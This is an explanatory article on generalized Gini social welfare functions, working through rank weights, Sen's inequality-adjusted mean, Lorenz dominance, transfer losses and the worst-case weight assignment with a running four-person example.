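# Gini social welfare weights: ranked utilities, worst-case assignment and Rawlsian maximin

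## Utility vectors, welfare functions and the Gini coefficient

A Gini social welfare function measures how good a distribution of well-being is for a group as a whole. It ranks people from worst-off to best-off, multiplies each person's well-being by a weight that never increases from one person to the next, and adds the results. The function is used in welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks policies by how well people fare under them. It is named after the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, whose coefficient of inequality underlies the best-known set of weights. Such functions fall between the utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's well-being with equal weight, and maximin, which ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off person is. The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous with an argument about what people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance.

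All of these rules start from a list of numbers. A utility is a number that stands for one person's well-being in a given outcome, and a utility vector lists one such number for each person. Suppose that a government can choose among three policies for a group of four people, with these results, written from worst-off to best-off:

- A = (1, 5, 9, 13)
- B = (3, 5, 7, 7)
- C = (4, 4, 4, 4)

The sum of the four utilities falls as equality rises, from 28 in A to 22 in B and 16 in C. A social welfare function turns each vector into a single number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The function depends only on the utilities, so two policies that produce the same utilities get the same score, even if one of them leaves people with more freedom or breaks a promise. Economists call this restriction welfarism, and people who reject it will have doubts about every rule below.

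### Are the numbers comparable?

Giving one person a utility of 5 and another a utility of 9 suggests that the second person is better off. Many twentieth-century economists refused to assume that utilities can be compared between people in this way. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". He proved that if one knows only how each person ranks three or more options, no method of combining the rankings meets five mild-looking conditions. The method must handle every possible set of preferences, produce a consistent overall ranking, rank one option above another when everyone does, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let one person's preferences always decide the result.

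The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* attributes this impossibility, for welfare judgements, to the lack of interpersonal comparisons. If people's levels of well-being, or their gains and losses, can be compared, some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions, including maximin and the utilitarian rule. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, likewise argue that allowing such comparisons is the most promising way to escape Arrow's result.

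How defensible the comparisons are depends on what the numbers measure. Felt pleasure is hard to compare, since each person has access only to their own. Incomes, or what Rawls called primary goods (rights, opportunities, income and similar all-purpose means), are easier to compare. Some applications avoid such comparisons. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) studies whose solar output a grid operator should cut when the network cannot carry it all, without assuming that a kilowatt is worth the same to every household. A Gini welfare function, however, requires comparisons of who is worse off than whom, and by how much.

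### Anonymity, Pareto and transfers

Economists usually test a welfare function against a few principles, which are easiest to see with two people.

Anonymity means that it does not matter who has which utility. The vectors (2, 8) and (8, 2) are equally good because they contain the same utilities with the people swapped. A rule can therefore be applied to utilities sorted by size, without recording whose they are.

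Under the weak Pareto principle, an outcome is better if everyone gains, so (3, 9) beats (2, 8). The strong Pareto principle requires only that someone gains and nobody loses, so (2, 9) also beats (2, 8). Neither ranks (2, 8) against (4, 5), because one person gains and the other loses. Most public policies also have both winners and losers, so the Pareto principle alone gives little guidance.

The transfer principle applies to some of those conflicts. Under it, moving utility from a better-off to a worse-off person, without loss and without swapping their ranks, does not make things worse. Going from (2, 8) to (4, 6) is an example. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, stated the idea for incomes and noted that a transfer reduces inequality most when it equals half the gap. For (2, 8), that means moving 3 units to reach (5, 5).

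Dalton favoured such transfers because he assumed that an extra pound adds less to the welfare of a rich person than to that of a poor one, so that moving money from rich to poor raises total welfare. This reason does not apply to transfers of utility itself, because the total is 10 both before and after the move from (2, 8) to (4, 6). Someone who thinks the move is an improvement must think that the distribution of well-being matters in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* likewise notes that a utilitarian can be averse to unequal incomes without being averse to unequal utilities.

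### The utilitarian rule, maximin and leximin

The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities or, when the number of people is fixed, equivalently by the mean. It satisfies the transfer principle only weakly, because a transfer leaves its score unchanged.

Maximin ranks outcomes only by the utility of the worst-off person. It is indifferent between (4, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 9) because the lowest utility is 4 in both, although one person has 5 units more in the second and nobody has less. Maximin thus violates the strong Pareto principle, though it satisfies the weak one.

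Leximin repairs this by comparing the worst-off first and, if they tie, the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. In the example, the first three positions tie at 4 and the fourth is 4 against 9, so leximin ranks (4, 4, 4, 9) higher. Rawls endorsed this version, which still gives the worst-off absolute priority because a gain higher up counts only when all the positions below it are tied.

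The utilitarian rule requires gains and losses to be comparable between people, while maximin requires utility levels to be comparable. In a choice for two people between (0, 9) and (4, 4), the utilitarian rule picks (0, 9), because 9 exceeds 8, and maximin picks (4, 4). Adding 10 to the first person's utility in both outcomes, as if that person's scale had started from a different zero, gives (10, 9) and (14, 4). The utilitarian rule still picks the first outcome, 19 against 18, because each person's gain or loss is unchanged. Maximin switches to the first outcome, because the worst-off person now has 9 there and 4 in the other. Taking the square root of every original number instead gives (0, 3) and (2, 2). The order of the utilities is unchanged, so maximin still picks the equal outcome, but the sizes of the gains and losses change, and the utilitarian rule now also picks the equal outcome,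 4 against 3.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient measures inequality by the gaps between people. In the recipe in *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, one writes down the absolute difference for every possible pair, averages these differences, and divides by twice the mean. For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ and mean m, the coefficient is

G = (sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²m).

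With four people there are 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs to average over, including four that pair a person with themselves and have a difference of zero. In A, the gaps between different people are 4, 8, 12, 4, 8 and 4, which sum to 40. Each gap counts twice, once in each order, so the total is 80 and the average is 80/16 = 5. The mean utility is 7, so the Gini coefficient is 5/(2 × 7) ≈ 0.357. In B, the gaps are 2, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 0, which sum to 14, so the average is 28/16 = 1.75. The mean is 5.5, so the coefficient is 1.75/(2 × 5.5) ≈ 0.159. In C there are no gaps, so the coefficient is 0.

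Counting the pairs of a person with themselves changes the coefficient. Without them, A's total of 80 would be averaged over 12 entries, and the coefficient would be 0.476. Gini's own ratio of 1914 left these pairs out. Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini Coefficient*, dates the modern version to the following year, when Gaetano Pietra derived it from the Lorenz curve, a graph of the share of the total that goes to the poorest quarter, half and so on. The modern version has the practical advantage of staying the same when a group is duplicated. If two copies of A are combined into a group of eight, the modern coefficient stays at 0.357, while Gini's ratio drops from 0.476 to 0.408. However, the modern coefficient never reaches 1. Its maximum for n people is (n − 1)/n, or 0.75 for a group of four. Both versions are still in use, so published figures for small groups can differ. For example, Matt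 and colleagues give (2, 1) a coefficient of 1/3, where the definition above gives 1/6.

Dalton judged the mean difference, which the Gini coefficient is based on, to be "perfectly sensitive to transfers". He said the same of the standard deviation, but called the mean deviation, the average distance from the mean, a bad measure because some transfers don't change it. If the best-off person in A gives 2 units to the next one down, the distribution becomes (1, 5, 11, 11). The average distance from the mean of 7 stays at 4, while the Gini coefficient falls from 0.357 to 0.321.

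### From inequality to welfare

A low Gini coefficient is a poor goal on its own. A policy that changed C, where everyone has 4, to (5, 5, 5, 9) would benefit everyone, but it would raise the coefficient from 0 to 0.125, so a planner who only minimised the coefficient would reject it. That planner would also be indifferent between (4, 4, 4, 4) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Matt and colleagues warn that a grid operator who minimised such an index could cut everybody's solar output for no benefit.

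In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen proposed a measure that combines the size of the total with its distribution by multiplying mean income by (1 − G). Applied to utilities, it gives 7 × (1 − 0.357) = 4.5 for A, 5.5 × (1 − 0.159) = 4.625 for B, and 4 for C. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls the result the "inequality-adjusted mean". Since G is half the average gap divided by the mean, Sen's formula equals the mean minus half the average gap, which is 7 − 2.5 for A and 5.5 − 0.875 for B.

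G is zero under perfect equality, so a group in which everybody has 4.5 also scores 4.5. By Sen's formula, A is therefore exactly as good as (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5). That equal distribution contains 18 units in total, compared with 28 in A. Under the formula, removing all inequality exactly makes up for losing 10 units. The loss is 10/28 ≈ 0.357 of A's total, which equals A's Gini coefficient.

The subtraction form is also useful because the zero point of utility may be arbitrary. The vectors (1, 4) and (2, 5) both have a gap of 3, but the Gini coefficient falls from 0.3 for the first to 0.214 for the second because the gap is a smaller fraction of the mean. Sen's formula rises from 1.75 to 2.75, which matches the one unit that each person gained. Adding the same constant to every utility in every outcome can therefore change how outcomes rank by Gini coefficient, but not how they rank by Gini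 welfare.

Stark and Budzinski (2021), in *A Social-Psychological Reconstruction of Amartya Sen’s Measures of Inequality and Social Welfare*, proved that a marginal gain to anyone, including the richest, raises Sen's measure of social welfare, even when it also raises the Gini coefficient. For example, when one person in C goes from 4 to 9, the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.179 and welfare rises from 4 to 4.3125. The penalty for greater inequality offsets most of the gain, but not all of it.

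Stark later came to regard this as a defect. *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient* (Stark, 2025) starts from Sen's remark that a poorer person may suffer "some depression on finding his income to be lower". Stark proposes to score a society by its total income minus the total of this stress, with adjustable weights on the two. For two people, once the weight on stress exceeds 2/3, a gain to the richer one lowers the score. With a weight of 0.8 on stress and 0.2 on income, (1, 1) scores 0.4 and (1.1, 2) scores 0.26, so the score falls even though both people become richer. That may be defensible for incomes, which don't include the pain of falling behind. It is much harder to defend for utilities, because a utility is supposed to cover everything that affects how well a person's life goes, including envy and stress, and a further deduction would count them twice.

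With the ordinary Gini measure in hand, the three policies can be set side by side.

| | Mean utility | Lowest utility | Gini coefficient | Mean × (1 − G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 5, 9, 13) | 7 | 1 | 0.357 | 4.5 |
| B = (3, 5, 7, 7) | 5.5 | 3 | 0.159 | 4.625 |
| C = (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A ranks first under the utilitarian rule, B under ordinary Gini welfare, and C under maximin. C also ranks first under leximin, since the worst-off positions are not tied. B's lead over A under Gini welfare is narrow. If the best-off person in A had 16 instead of 13, A would score 4.6875 and overtake B. No such increase would change the maximin choice, because the worst-off person in A would still have 1.

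## How weights attached to ranks work

One can also reach Sen's score, mean utility times (1 − G), without working out a Gini coefficient. Sort the four utilities from worst to best, multiply them by 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 in that order, and add the results. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, studied the class of rules that results from allowing other weights in place of these four. If x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ are the sorted utilities of n people, a generalized Gini welfare function has the form

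W = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0 and the weights sum to 1. Mosler (2021), in *Representative endowments and uniform Gini orderings of multi-attribute welfare*, credits the matching inequality index, the mean minus W, to a 1976 paper by Mehran, and the axioms behind it to Weymark.

Because the weights sum to 1, a group in which everyone has 4 scores 4, whatever the weights are. Like Sen's score, W can therefore be read as an equally shared level of well-being. *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) instead sets the largest weight to 1, which multiplies every score by the same number and leaves the rankings unchanged. *The Measurement of Welfare Change* (Bossert and Dutta, 2018) differs more substantively by requiring every weight to be positive and strictly smaller than the one before it. This excludes the utilitarian rule,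 whose weights are all 1/n, and maximin, whose weights are 1, 0, …, 0. The looser definition above includes both.

With the ordinary Gini weights, the calculation for the three policies runs as follows.

| Position | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | 7/16 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 7 × 3 = 21 | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| Second | 5/16 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Third | 3/16 | 3 × 9 = 27 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
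| Best-off | 1/16 | 1 × 13 = 13 | 1 × 7 = 7 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Sum | | 72 | 74 | 64 |
| Welfare (sum ÷ 16) | | 4.5 | 4.625 | 4 |

For n people, the ordinary Gini weight at position k from the bottom is (2n − 2k + 1)/n². Many authors use reverse ranks, which give four people weights in the proportions 4, 3, 2, 1. Creedy and Subramanian (2022), in *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements*, note that the two versions differ slightly in small groups and hardly at all in large ones. For four people, the difference can change a decision. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, A scores 5 and B scores 4.8, so A comes first.

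### A weight belongs to a position

Bossert and Dutta describe the weights as "assigned to the positions in an income distribution". The weight 5/16, for example, goes to whoever is second from the bottom, and a person's weight changes when their rank changes.

Suppose the person with utility 5 in A moves to a different utility while the others stay at 1, 9 and 13. Between 1 and 9 this person is second from the bottom, and each extra unit adds 5/16 to welfare. Between 9 and 13 they are third, and each unit adds 3/16. Above 13 they are the best-off, and each unit adds 1/16. Welfare therefore rises from 4.5 when this person has 5 to 5.75 when they have 9, 6.5 when they have 13 and 6.75 when they have 17. A graph of welfare against this person's utility consists of straight segments and bends wherever they change places with someone else.

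Welfare changes continuously with each person's utility, but at a tie its slope depends on whether the utility rises or falls. When two people both have 9, it makes no difference which of them gets the weight 5/16 and which gets 3/16, because both weights multiply the same number. But a gain to either person counts at 3/16 per unit, and a loss at 5/16. In C all four people are tied, so a gain to any one of them counts at 1/16 per unit and a loss at 7/16. Raising one person in C from 4 to 9 therefore increases welfare by only 5/16.

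The bends make the function awkward to maximise, since standard methods follow a slope and the function has no single slope at a bend. But as one person's utility rises, the slope can only fall at each bend, because a person's weight never increases as they move up the ranking. Each further unit for that person therefore adds no more than the last. The function is also concave as a whole, meaning that a blend of two utility vectors scores at least as high as the same blend of their scores. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) proves this in one line by treating W as the lowest score that any assignment of the weights to people could produce.

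### Adding vectors that rank people in the same order

As long as people keep the same ranking, W is an ordinary weighted sum, so the score of two vectors added together is the sum of their scores. Suppose the four people are ranked in the same order in A and B, and each person receives both amounts. The combined vector is (4, 10, 16, 20), which scores 146/16 = 9.125, the sum of A's 4.5 and B's 4.625.

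This breaks down if people are ranked differently in the two vectors. Suppose the order in B is the reverse of the order in A, so that B contributes (7, 7, 5, 3). The combined vector is now (8, 12, 14, 16). The total is still 50, but the score is 10.875 because inequality in B partly offsets inequality in A. The person with 8 is still at the bottom, so the weight of 7/16 now applies to the 7 this person receives from B instead of a 3.

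Weymark's axiom of weak independence of income source corresponds to this limited additivity. If one distribution is at least as good as another, it stays so when both receive the same addition, provided that all three vectors run from worst to best. Without this proviso, the ranking can reverse. Suppose a grant gives 4 units to the first person listed, who is the worst-off in both A and B. A becomes (5, 5, 9, 13) and scores 6.25. B becomes (7, 5, 7, 7), which sorts to (5, 7, 7, 7) and scores 6.125. A has overtaken B because the whole grant counts at 7/16 per unit in A, whereas in B the recipient passes the second person halfway through, and the last 2 units count at only 5/16 each.

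### A mixture of averages

It is not obvious what a weight of 5/16 on the second position means. The sorted sum is easier to interpret when rewritten in terms of groups at the bottom.

Let Tₖ be the total utility of the k worst-off people. The utility at position k is then Tₖ − Tₖ₋₁, the amount by which the running total grows when one more person joins the group. Putting this into the formula for W and collecting the terms for each running total gives

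W = (w₁ − w₂)T₁ + (w₂ − w₃)T₂ + … + wₙTₙ.

No coefficient is negative, because the weights never rise from one rank to the next. Do and Usunier use the function in this form. Each Tₖ equals k times the average utility of the k worst-off people, so welfare is also a weighted average of these averages. The average for the bottom k has weight k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁), with wₙ₊₁ set to zero, and these weights also sum to 1.

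For the ordinary Gini weights and four people, the successive drops are 2, 2, 2 and 1 sixteenths. Multiplying them by 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives mixture weights of 2, 4, 6 and 4 sixteenths. In A the worst-off person has 1, the worst-off two average 3, the worst-off three average 5, and all four average 7. Hence

W(A) = (2 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 6 × 5 + 4 × 7)/16 = 72/16 = 4.5.

For B the averages are 3, 4, 5 and 5.5, and the same mixture gives 74/16 = 4.625.

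A generalized Gini function can therefore serve as a compromise among people who agree that the worst-off matter most but disagree about how many people count as worst-off. Maximin puts all the mixture weight on the single worst-off person, and the utilitarian rule puts it all on the average of everyone. Changing one number moves the single-parameter Gini family between these two rules. Do and Usunier use a simpler compromise for an online recommender system, where utilities measure how well each user's recommendations suit them. They combine the total utility of the least satisfied users, who make up a chosen share of all users, with the total for everyone. In the four-person example, giving equal mixture weight to the average of the bottom two and the average of all four yields 5 for A, 4.75 for B and 4 for C. The corresponding weights on positions are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Since the bottom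 two positions have the same weight, a transfer from the second worst-off to the worst-off would not raise the score.

The ordinary Gini weights put little emphasis on very small groups of the poorest people. In a large population, the mixture weight on a group is proportional to its size, so groups no larger than the poorest tenth together receive only about 1 per cent of the mixture weight. But the poorest tenth also belong to every larger group, so the rank weights on their positions add up to about 19 per cent, nearly twice their share of the population.

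### The lower of two random draws

The odd numbers 7, 5, 3 and 1 have a simple origin. Pick one of the four people at random, then pick again from all four, so that the same person may come up twice, and write down the lower of the two utilities. For A, the sixteen equally likely results are:

| First draw ↓ / second draw → | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **5** | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
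| **9** | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| **13** | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

The utility 1 appears seven times, 5 five times, 9 three times and 13 once. The sixteen entries average 4.5, which is A's ordinary Gini welfare. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* defines Sen's inequality-adjusted mean the same way, as the expected minimum of two incomes drawn with replacement.

The expected lower utility in a pair of draws equals the mean times (1 − G) for any vector. Each pair consists of a lower and a higher utility, so the mean lies halfway between the expected lower value and the expected higher value. The distance between these two values is the average gap. The expected lower value is therefore the mean minus half the average gap, which is the subtraction form of Sen's measure. In A, the expected lower value is 4.5 and the expected higher value is 9.5, so the midpoint is 7 and the average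 gap is 5.

Farris (2010), in *The Gini Index and Measures of Inequality*, recommends explaining the Gini coefficient in conversation by describing the average income of the poorer of two randomly chosen families. The Gini coefficient of family income in the United States in 2006 was about 0.47, so the poorer of two American families picked at random had, on average, about 53 per cent of the mean income. With a mean of roughly $66,570, that comes to about $35,000.

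In small groups, it matters whether the two draws are made with replacement. If the second draw must be a different person, the weights become 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. The best-off person is never the lower of two different people, so a gain at the top adds nothing to the score. A then scores 3.67, B 4.33 and C 4, which moves C above A. This version matches Gini's own ratio, which doesn't pair people with themselves.

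Creedy and Subramanian report that Sen justified the Gini weights by taking the welfare of any pair of people to be the income of the poorer, and the welfare of society to be the average over all pairs. Gajdos (2002) gives a more general form in *Measuring Inequalities without Linearity in Envy*, where every generalized Gini function is a weighted sum over all possible groups in the society, each valued at the utility of its worst-off member. The ordinary Gini weights require only groups of one and two. With four people, each single person has weight 1/16 and each pair has weight 2/16. In A the single utilities sum to 28 and the minimums of the six pairs sum to 22, so welfare is again (28 + 2 × 22)/16 = 4.5.

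Gajdos, following the decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, reads the pair terms as a concern about envy, with the poorer member of each pair envying the richer. In the vector (0, 1, 1), the ordinary Gini then treats the first person's envy as the sum of two separate envies, one for each better-off person. Gilboa and Schmeidler suspected that the envy would be greater than that sum, because this person can justly complain that "Everyone is better off than I am". A positive weight on the group of three captures the extra complaint. This is reasonable for incomes, but for utilities it would count envy twice, as Stark's deduction for stress does. In that case, the weight on larger groups is better understood as an outside judgement about how much it matters to be at the very bottom.

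### When all the weights give the same ranking

The choice of weights is often hard to defend in detail, but the running totals show when the choice does not matter.

| People counted from the bottom | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 28 | 22 | 16 |

If one vector's running total is at least as high as another's at every step, every generalized Gini function scores the first at least as high, because W is a sum of the running totals with coefficients that are never negative. If the first vector's running total is lower at some step k, at least one function in the class scores it lower. That function gives the k worst-off people a weight of 1/k each and everyone else zero, which is a permitted set of weights, so it scores each vector by the average of its bottom k. All the functions in the class therefore agree on a pair of vectors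 exactly when the running totals do not cross, though they may touch.

The generalized Lorenz curve plots the running totals, each divided by the size of the population, against the share of people counted. One vector has generalized Lorenz dominance over another if its curve is nowhere below the other's. The ordinary Gini welfare is twice the area under this curve. For A, the curve's heights are 0.25, 1.5, 3.75 and 7, and the area is 2.25, so the welfare is again 4.5.

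Dominance can rank some vectors that the Pareto principle cannot. The vector (3, 4, 9, 13) has running totals of 3, 7, 16 and 29, all higher than A's, so it ranks above A for every choice of weights even though its second position is 4 and A's is 5.

The cumulative totals for A and B cross: B is ahead at the first two steps, they tie at the third, and A is ahead at the fourth. A's lead over B in weighted welfare is 6w₄ − 2(w₁ − w₃), so A wins if w₁ − w₃ is less than 3w₄. With the ordinary Gini weights, w₁ − w₃ is 4 and 3w₄ is 3, so B wins narrowly. With reverse ranks, w₁ − w₃ is 2 and 3w₄ is 3, so A wins. C's totals also cross those of A and B, so every comparison among the three policies depends on the weights.

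Generalized Lorenz dominance also applies to rules outside the Gini class. Some rules apply an increasing concave function, such as the logarithm or the square root, to each person's utility and then average the results. One vector is at least as good as another under every such rule exactly when the first has generalized Lorenz dominance over the second. Someone who rejects rank-based weights but gives priority to the worse-off in this way therefore has to accept the same verdicts whenever the curves do not cross. Trannoy and Weymark (2007) set out this theorem in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*. Nanak Kakwani and Anthony Shorrocks applied it to income distributions in the 1980s, and for groups of equal size it goes back to Tomić in 1949.

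Generalized Gini functions and sums of concave transformations differ when the question is about changes in welfare rather than levels. Bossert and Dutta asked when welfare can be said to have risen more in one country than in another. For generalized Gini functions, the test has the same form as before but uses the gain at each position. Add up the gains from the bottom, and if one country's running total is never behind, its welfare rose at least as much for every choice of weights. A sum of concave transformations can contradict this test. Suppose one pair of people goes from (100, 100) to (102, 102) and another from (1, 1) to (2, 2). The first pair gains more at both positions, so its welfare rises more under every generalized Gini function. But the sum of logarithms rises by about 0.04 for the first pair and 1.39 for the second.

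Bossert and Dutta regard their result as a strong argument for the generalized Ginis, since no other inequality-averse functions allow such comparisons. A critic could use the same example against the generalized Ginis, because many people would say that doubling a very low level of well-being matters more than adding 2 to a high one, and weights that depend only on rank do not reflect the difference between the two starting points.

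### How much a transfer may lose

When utility, or the resources that produce it, is transferred between people, some is usually lost. Economists compare this to carrying water in a leaky bucket and ask how large the leak can be before the transfer stops being worthwhile. For a generalized Gini function, the weights determine the answer, as long as the transfer is too small to change anyone's rank.

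Taking one unit from the best-off person in a group of four lowers welfare by w₄. If a fraction L disappears, the worst-off person receives 1 − L, which raises welfare by w₁(1 − L). The transfer breaks even when the two are equal, so the largest acceptable loss is

L = 1 − w₄/w₁.

If the worst-off person's weight is seven times the best-off person's, a transfer from the best-off to the worst-off can lose 6/7 of the amount taken, or about 86 per cent, without lowering the score. In A, taking 3.5 units from the best-off person and giving 0.5 to the worst-off produces (1.5, 5, 9, 9.5). This still scores 4.5, although the total has fallen from 28 to 25.

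The tolerance shrinks when the giver and the receiver stand closer together.

| Transfer | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| Best-off to worst-off | 6/7 (86%) |
| Best-off to second | 4/5 (80%) |
| Best-off to third | 2/3 (67%) |
| Third to worst-off | 4/7 (57%) |
| Third to second | 2/5 (40%) |
| Second to worst-off | 2/7 (29%) |

Going from policy A to policy B takes 6 units from the best-off person and 2 from the third, and gives 2 to the worst-off, so three quarters of the amount taken is lost. The weighted gain to the worst-off is 14/16 and the weighted loss to the others is 12/16, so the move raises welfare slightly. Going from B to C takes 7 units and delivers 1, so 6/7 is lost. A transfer from top to bottom can lose that much, but no more, without lowering welfare. Here, however, 4 of the 7 units come from the second and third positions, which have larger weights than the top.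 The weighted gain is 7/16 and the weighted loss is 17/16, so the move lowers welfare under the ordinary Gini weights.

A lossless transfer from one person to the next one down raises ordinary Gini welfare by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, which is 2/16 per unit for four people. Gajdos shows that dropping this uniformity brings groups of three or more into the formula. Someone who thinks a transfer near the bottom does more good than one near the top needs weights that fall by smaller steps further up the ranking. One of the sets that Creedy and Subramanian study, built from the Fibonacci numbers, gives four people weights in the proportions 7, 4, 2 and 1, starting with the worst-off. Up to 6/7 of a transfer from top to bottom can still be lost before welfare falls, but the limit for a transfer from the second-worst-off to the worst-off rises from 2/7 to 3/7.

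Creedy and Subramanian stress that for any Gini measure the acceptable loss depends only on the two people's ranks, not on their incomes. The measures that Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970 instead put each income through a concave function. If that function is the logarithm, the largest acceptable loss on a small transfer is one minus the ratio of the poorer person's income to the richer person's. If the numbers in A are treated as incomes, this limit is 92 per cent for a transfer from the top person to the bottom one. In the nearly equal group (8.7, 8.8, 8.9, 9.0), it is about 3 per cent. The ordinary Gini weights allow a loss of 86 per cent in both groups.

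The rule allows six sevenths of a transfer to be lost even between people who are almost equally well off. The amounts are small, because this high rate applies only until someone's rank changes, which in the second group happens after a tenth of a unit. The ordinary Gini welfare of that group is 8.7875 against a mean of 8.85, so the rule would allow a loss of at most 0.25 of its 35.4 units to remove all inequality. In A the limit is 10 of 28 units.

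## Why the worst assignment of weights is the sorted one

The definition of a generalized Gini welfare function sorts people first and attaches the weights afterwards. The sorting is not essential. Take the four ordinary Gini weights, 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, hand them out to the four people in every possible way, compute the weighted sum each time, and keep the lowest result. That lowest result is the welfare score. In symbols, for weights that never rise with rank,

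W(x) = min over all σ of (w_σ(1)x₁ + w_σ(2)x₂ + … + w_σ(n)xₙ),

where σ is an assignment of weights, meaning a permutation that settles which person receives which weight. The people can now stand in any order.

Four weights can go to four people in 24 ways. For A = (1, 5, 9, 13), the 24 weighted sums are:

| Weighted sum | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
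| Number of assignments | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The lowest of A's 24 sums, 4.5, is its Gini welfare, which is the expected value of the lower utility in two random draws. The highest, 9.5, is the expected value of the higher one. The average is 7, the mean utility, because each person holds each weight in six of the assignments and so has an average weight of 1/4. For B the sums range from 4.625 to 6.375, with a mean of 5.5. For C every assignment gives 4, because everyone has the same utility.

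Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards*, use the identity to train software that serves several users at once. They justify it in one sentence, saying that the sum is lowest when the largest weight goes to the smallest utility, the second largest to the second smallest, and so on. Do and Usunier derive it from the rearrangement inequality, a general theorem about sums of products. The inequality has a short proof.

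### Swapping two weights

Suppose an assignment gives the weight a to a person with utility x, and a larger weight b to a person with a higher utility y. Together they contribute ax + by to the sum. If they exchange weights, they contribute bx + ay, and the change is

(bx + ay) − (ax + by) = −(b − a)(y − x).

Both brackets are positive and nobody else's contribution changes, so swapping two people's weights lowers the sum whenever the better-off person has the larger weight.

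Each further swap of such a pair lowers the sum, so no assignment can come up twice. Because there are finitely many assignments, the swapping must stop, and it stops only when no better-off person holds a larger weight than a worse-off one, which is the sorted assignment. Every other assignment therefore has a sum at least as high. If two people have the same utility, swapping their weights doesn't change the sum, so several assignments can give the lowest sum. In B, where two people have utility 7, two assignments do.

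For A, six swaps lead from the highest sum to the lowest. The weights below are in sixteenths.

| Weight on the person with 1 | Weight on the person with 5 | Weight on the person with 9 | Weight on the person with 13 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |

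Each swap exchanges two weights that differ by 2/16, so it lowers the sum by an eighth of the utility gap between the two people. The third swap lowers the sum the most because it is between the people with utilities 1 and 13, the largest gap. The argument uses only gaps between utilities, so it also works when some utilities are negative.

The worst assignment must be found separately for each outcome. Take two people, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and the outcomes (2, 8) and (8, 2). If the first person always holds the larger weight, the outcomes score 3.5 and 6.5, which violates anonymity. If each outcome gets its own worst assignment, both score 3.5, so the rule treats the two people alike even though the weights are unequal.

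### Concavity, and weights that rise with rank

The identity gives a quick proof that W is concave. Some assignment of the weights gives the average of two utility vectors x and y its lowest weighted sum. Under that assignment, the sum for the average is halfway between the sums for x and y, which are at least W(x) and W(y). So W of the average is at least the average of W(x) and W(y), and the same reasoning works for any other mix of x and y.

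This also explains why A and B together scored 10.875 when B ranked the four people in the opposite order from A, but only 9.125 when the orders matched. The same assignment of weights has to apply to both A and B. The worst assignment for the combined vector (8, 12, 14, 16) puts 7/16 on the person who has 1 in A and 7 in B. That assignment is the worst for A, at 4.5, but the best for B, at 6.375.

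The transfer principle follows too. A transfer of 2 turns (2, 8) into (4, 6), which is two thirds of (2, 8) plus one third of (8, 2). The vectors (2, 8) and (8, 2) have the same score, so (4, 6) scores at least as high.

The identity also limits the effect of measurement errors. If each person's utility is off by at most e, then because the weights sum to 1, each of the 24 sums is off by at most e, and so is the lowest sum. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* proves this bound and uses it for allocation problems where the planner must estimate utilities from experience. B scores 0.125 higher than A under the ordinary Gini weights, so errors of up to 0.0625 per person cannot reverse the ranking.

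If the weights rise with rank, the sign in the swapping argument flips and the sorted sum becomes the highest of the 24 possible sums. With weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7 sixteenths from worst-off to best-off, A scores 9.5, B 6.375 and C 4. The function is then convex, so blending tends to lower the score, and so do transfers to the worse-off. For example, moving one unit from the person with 13 to the person with 1 subtracts 7/16 from the score and adds only 1/16.

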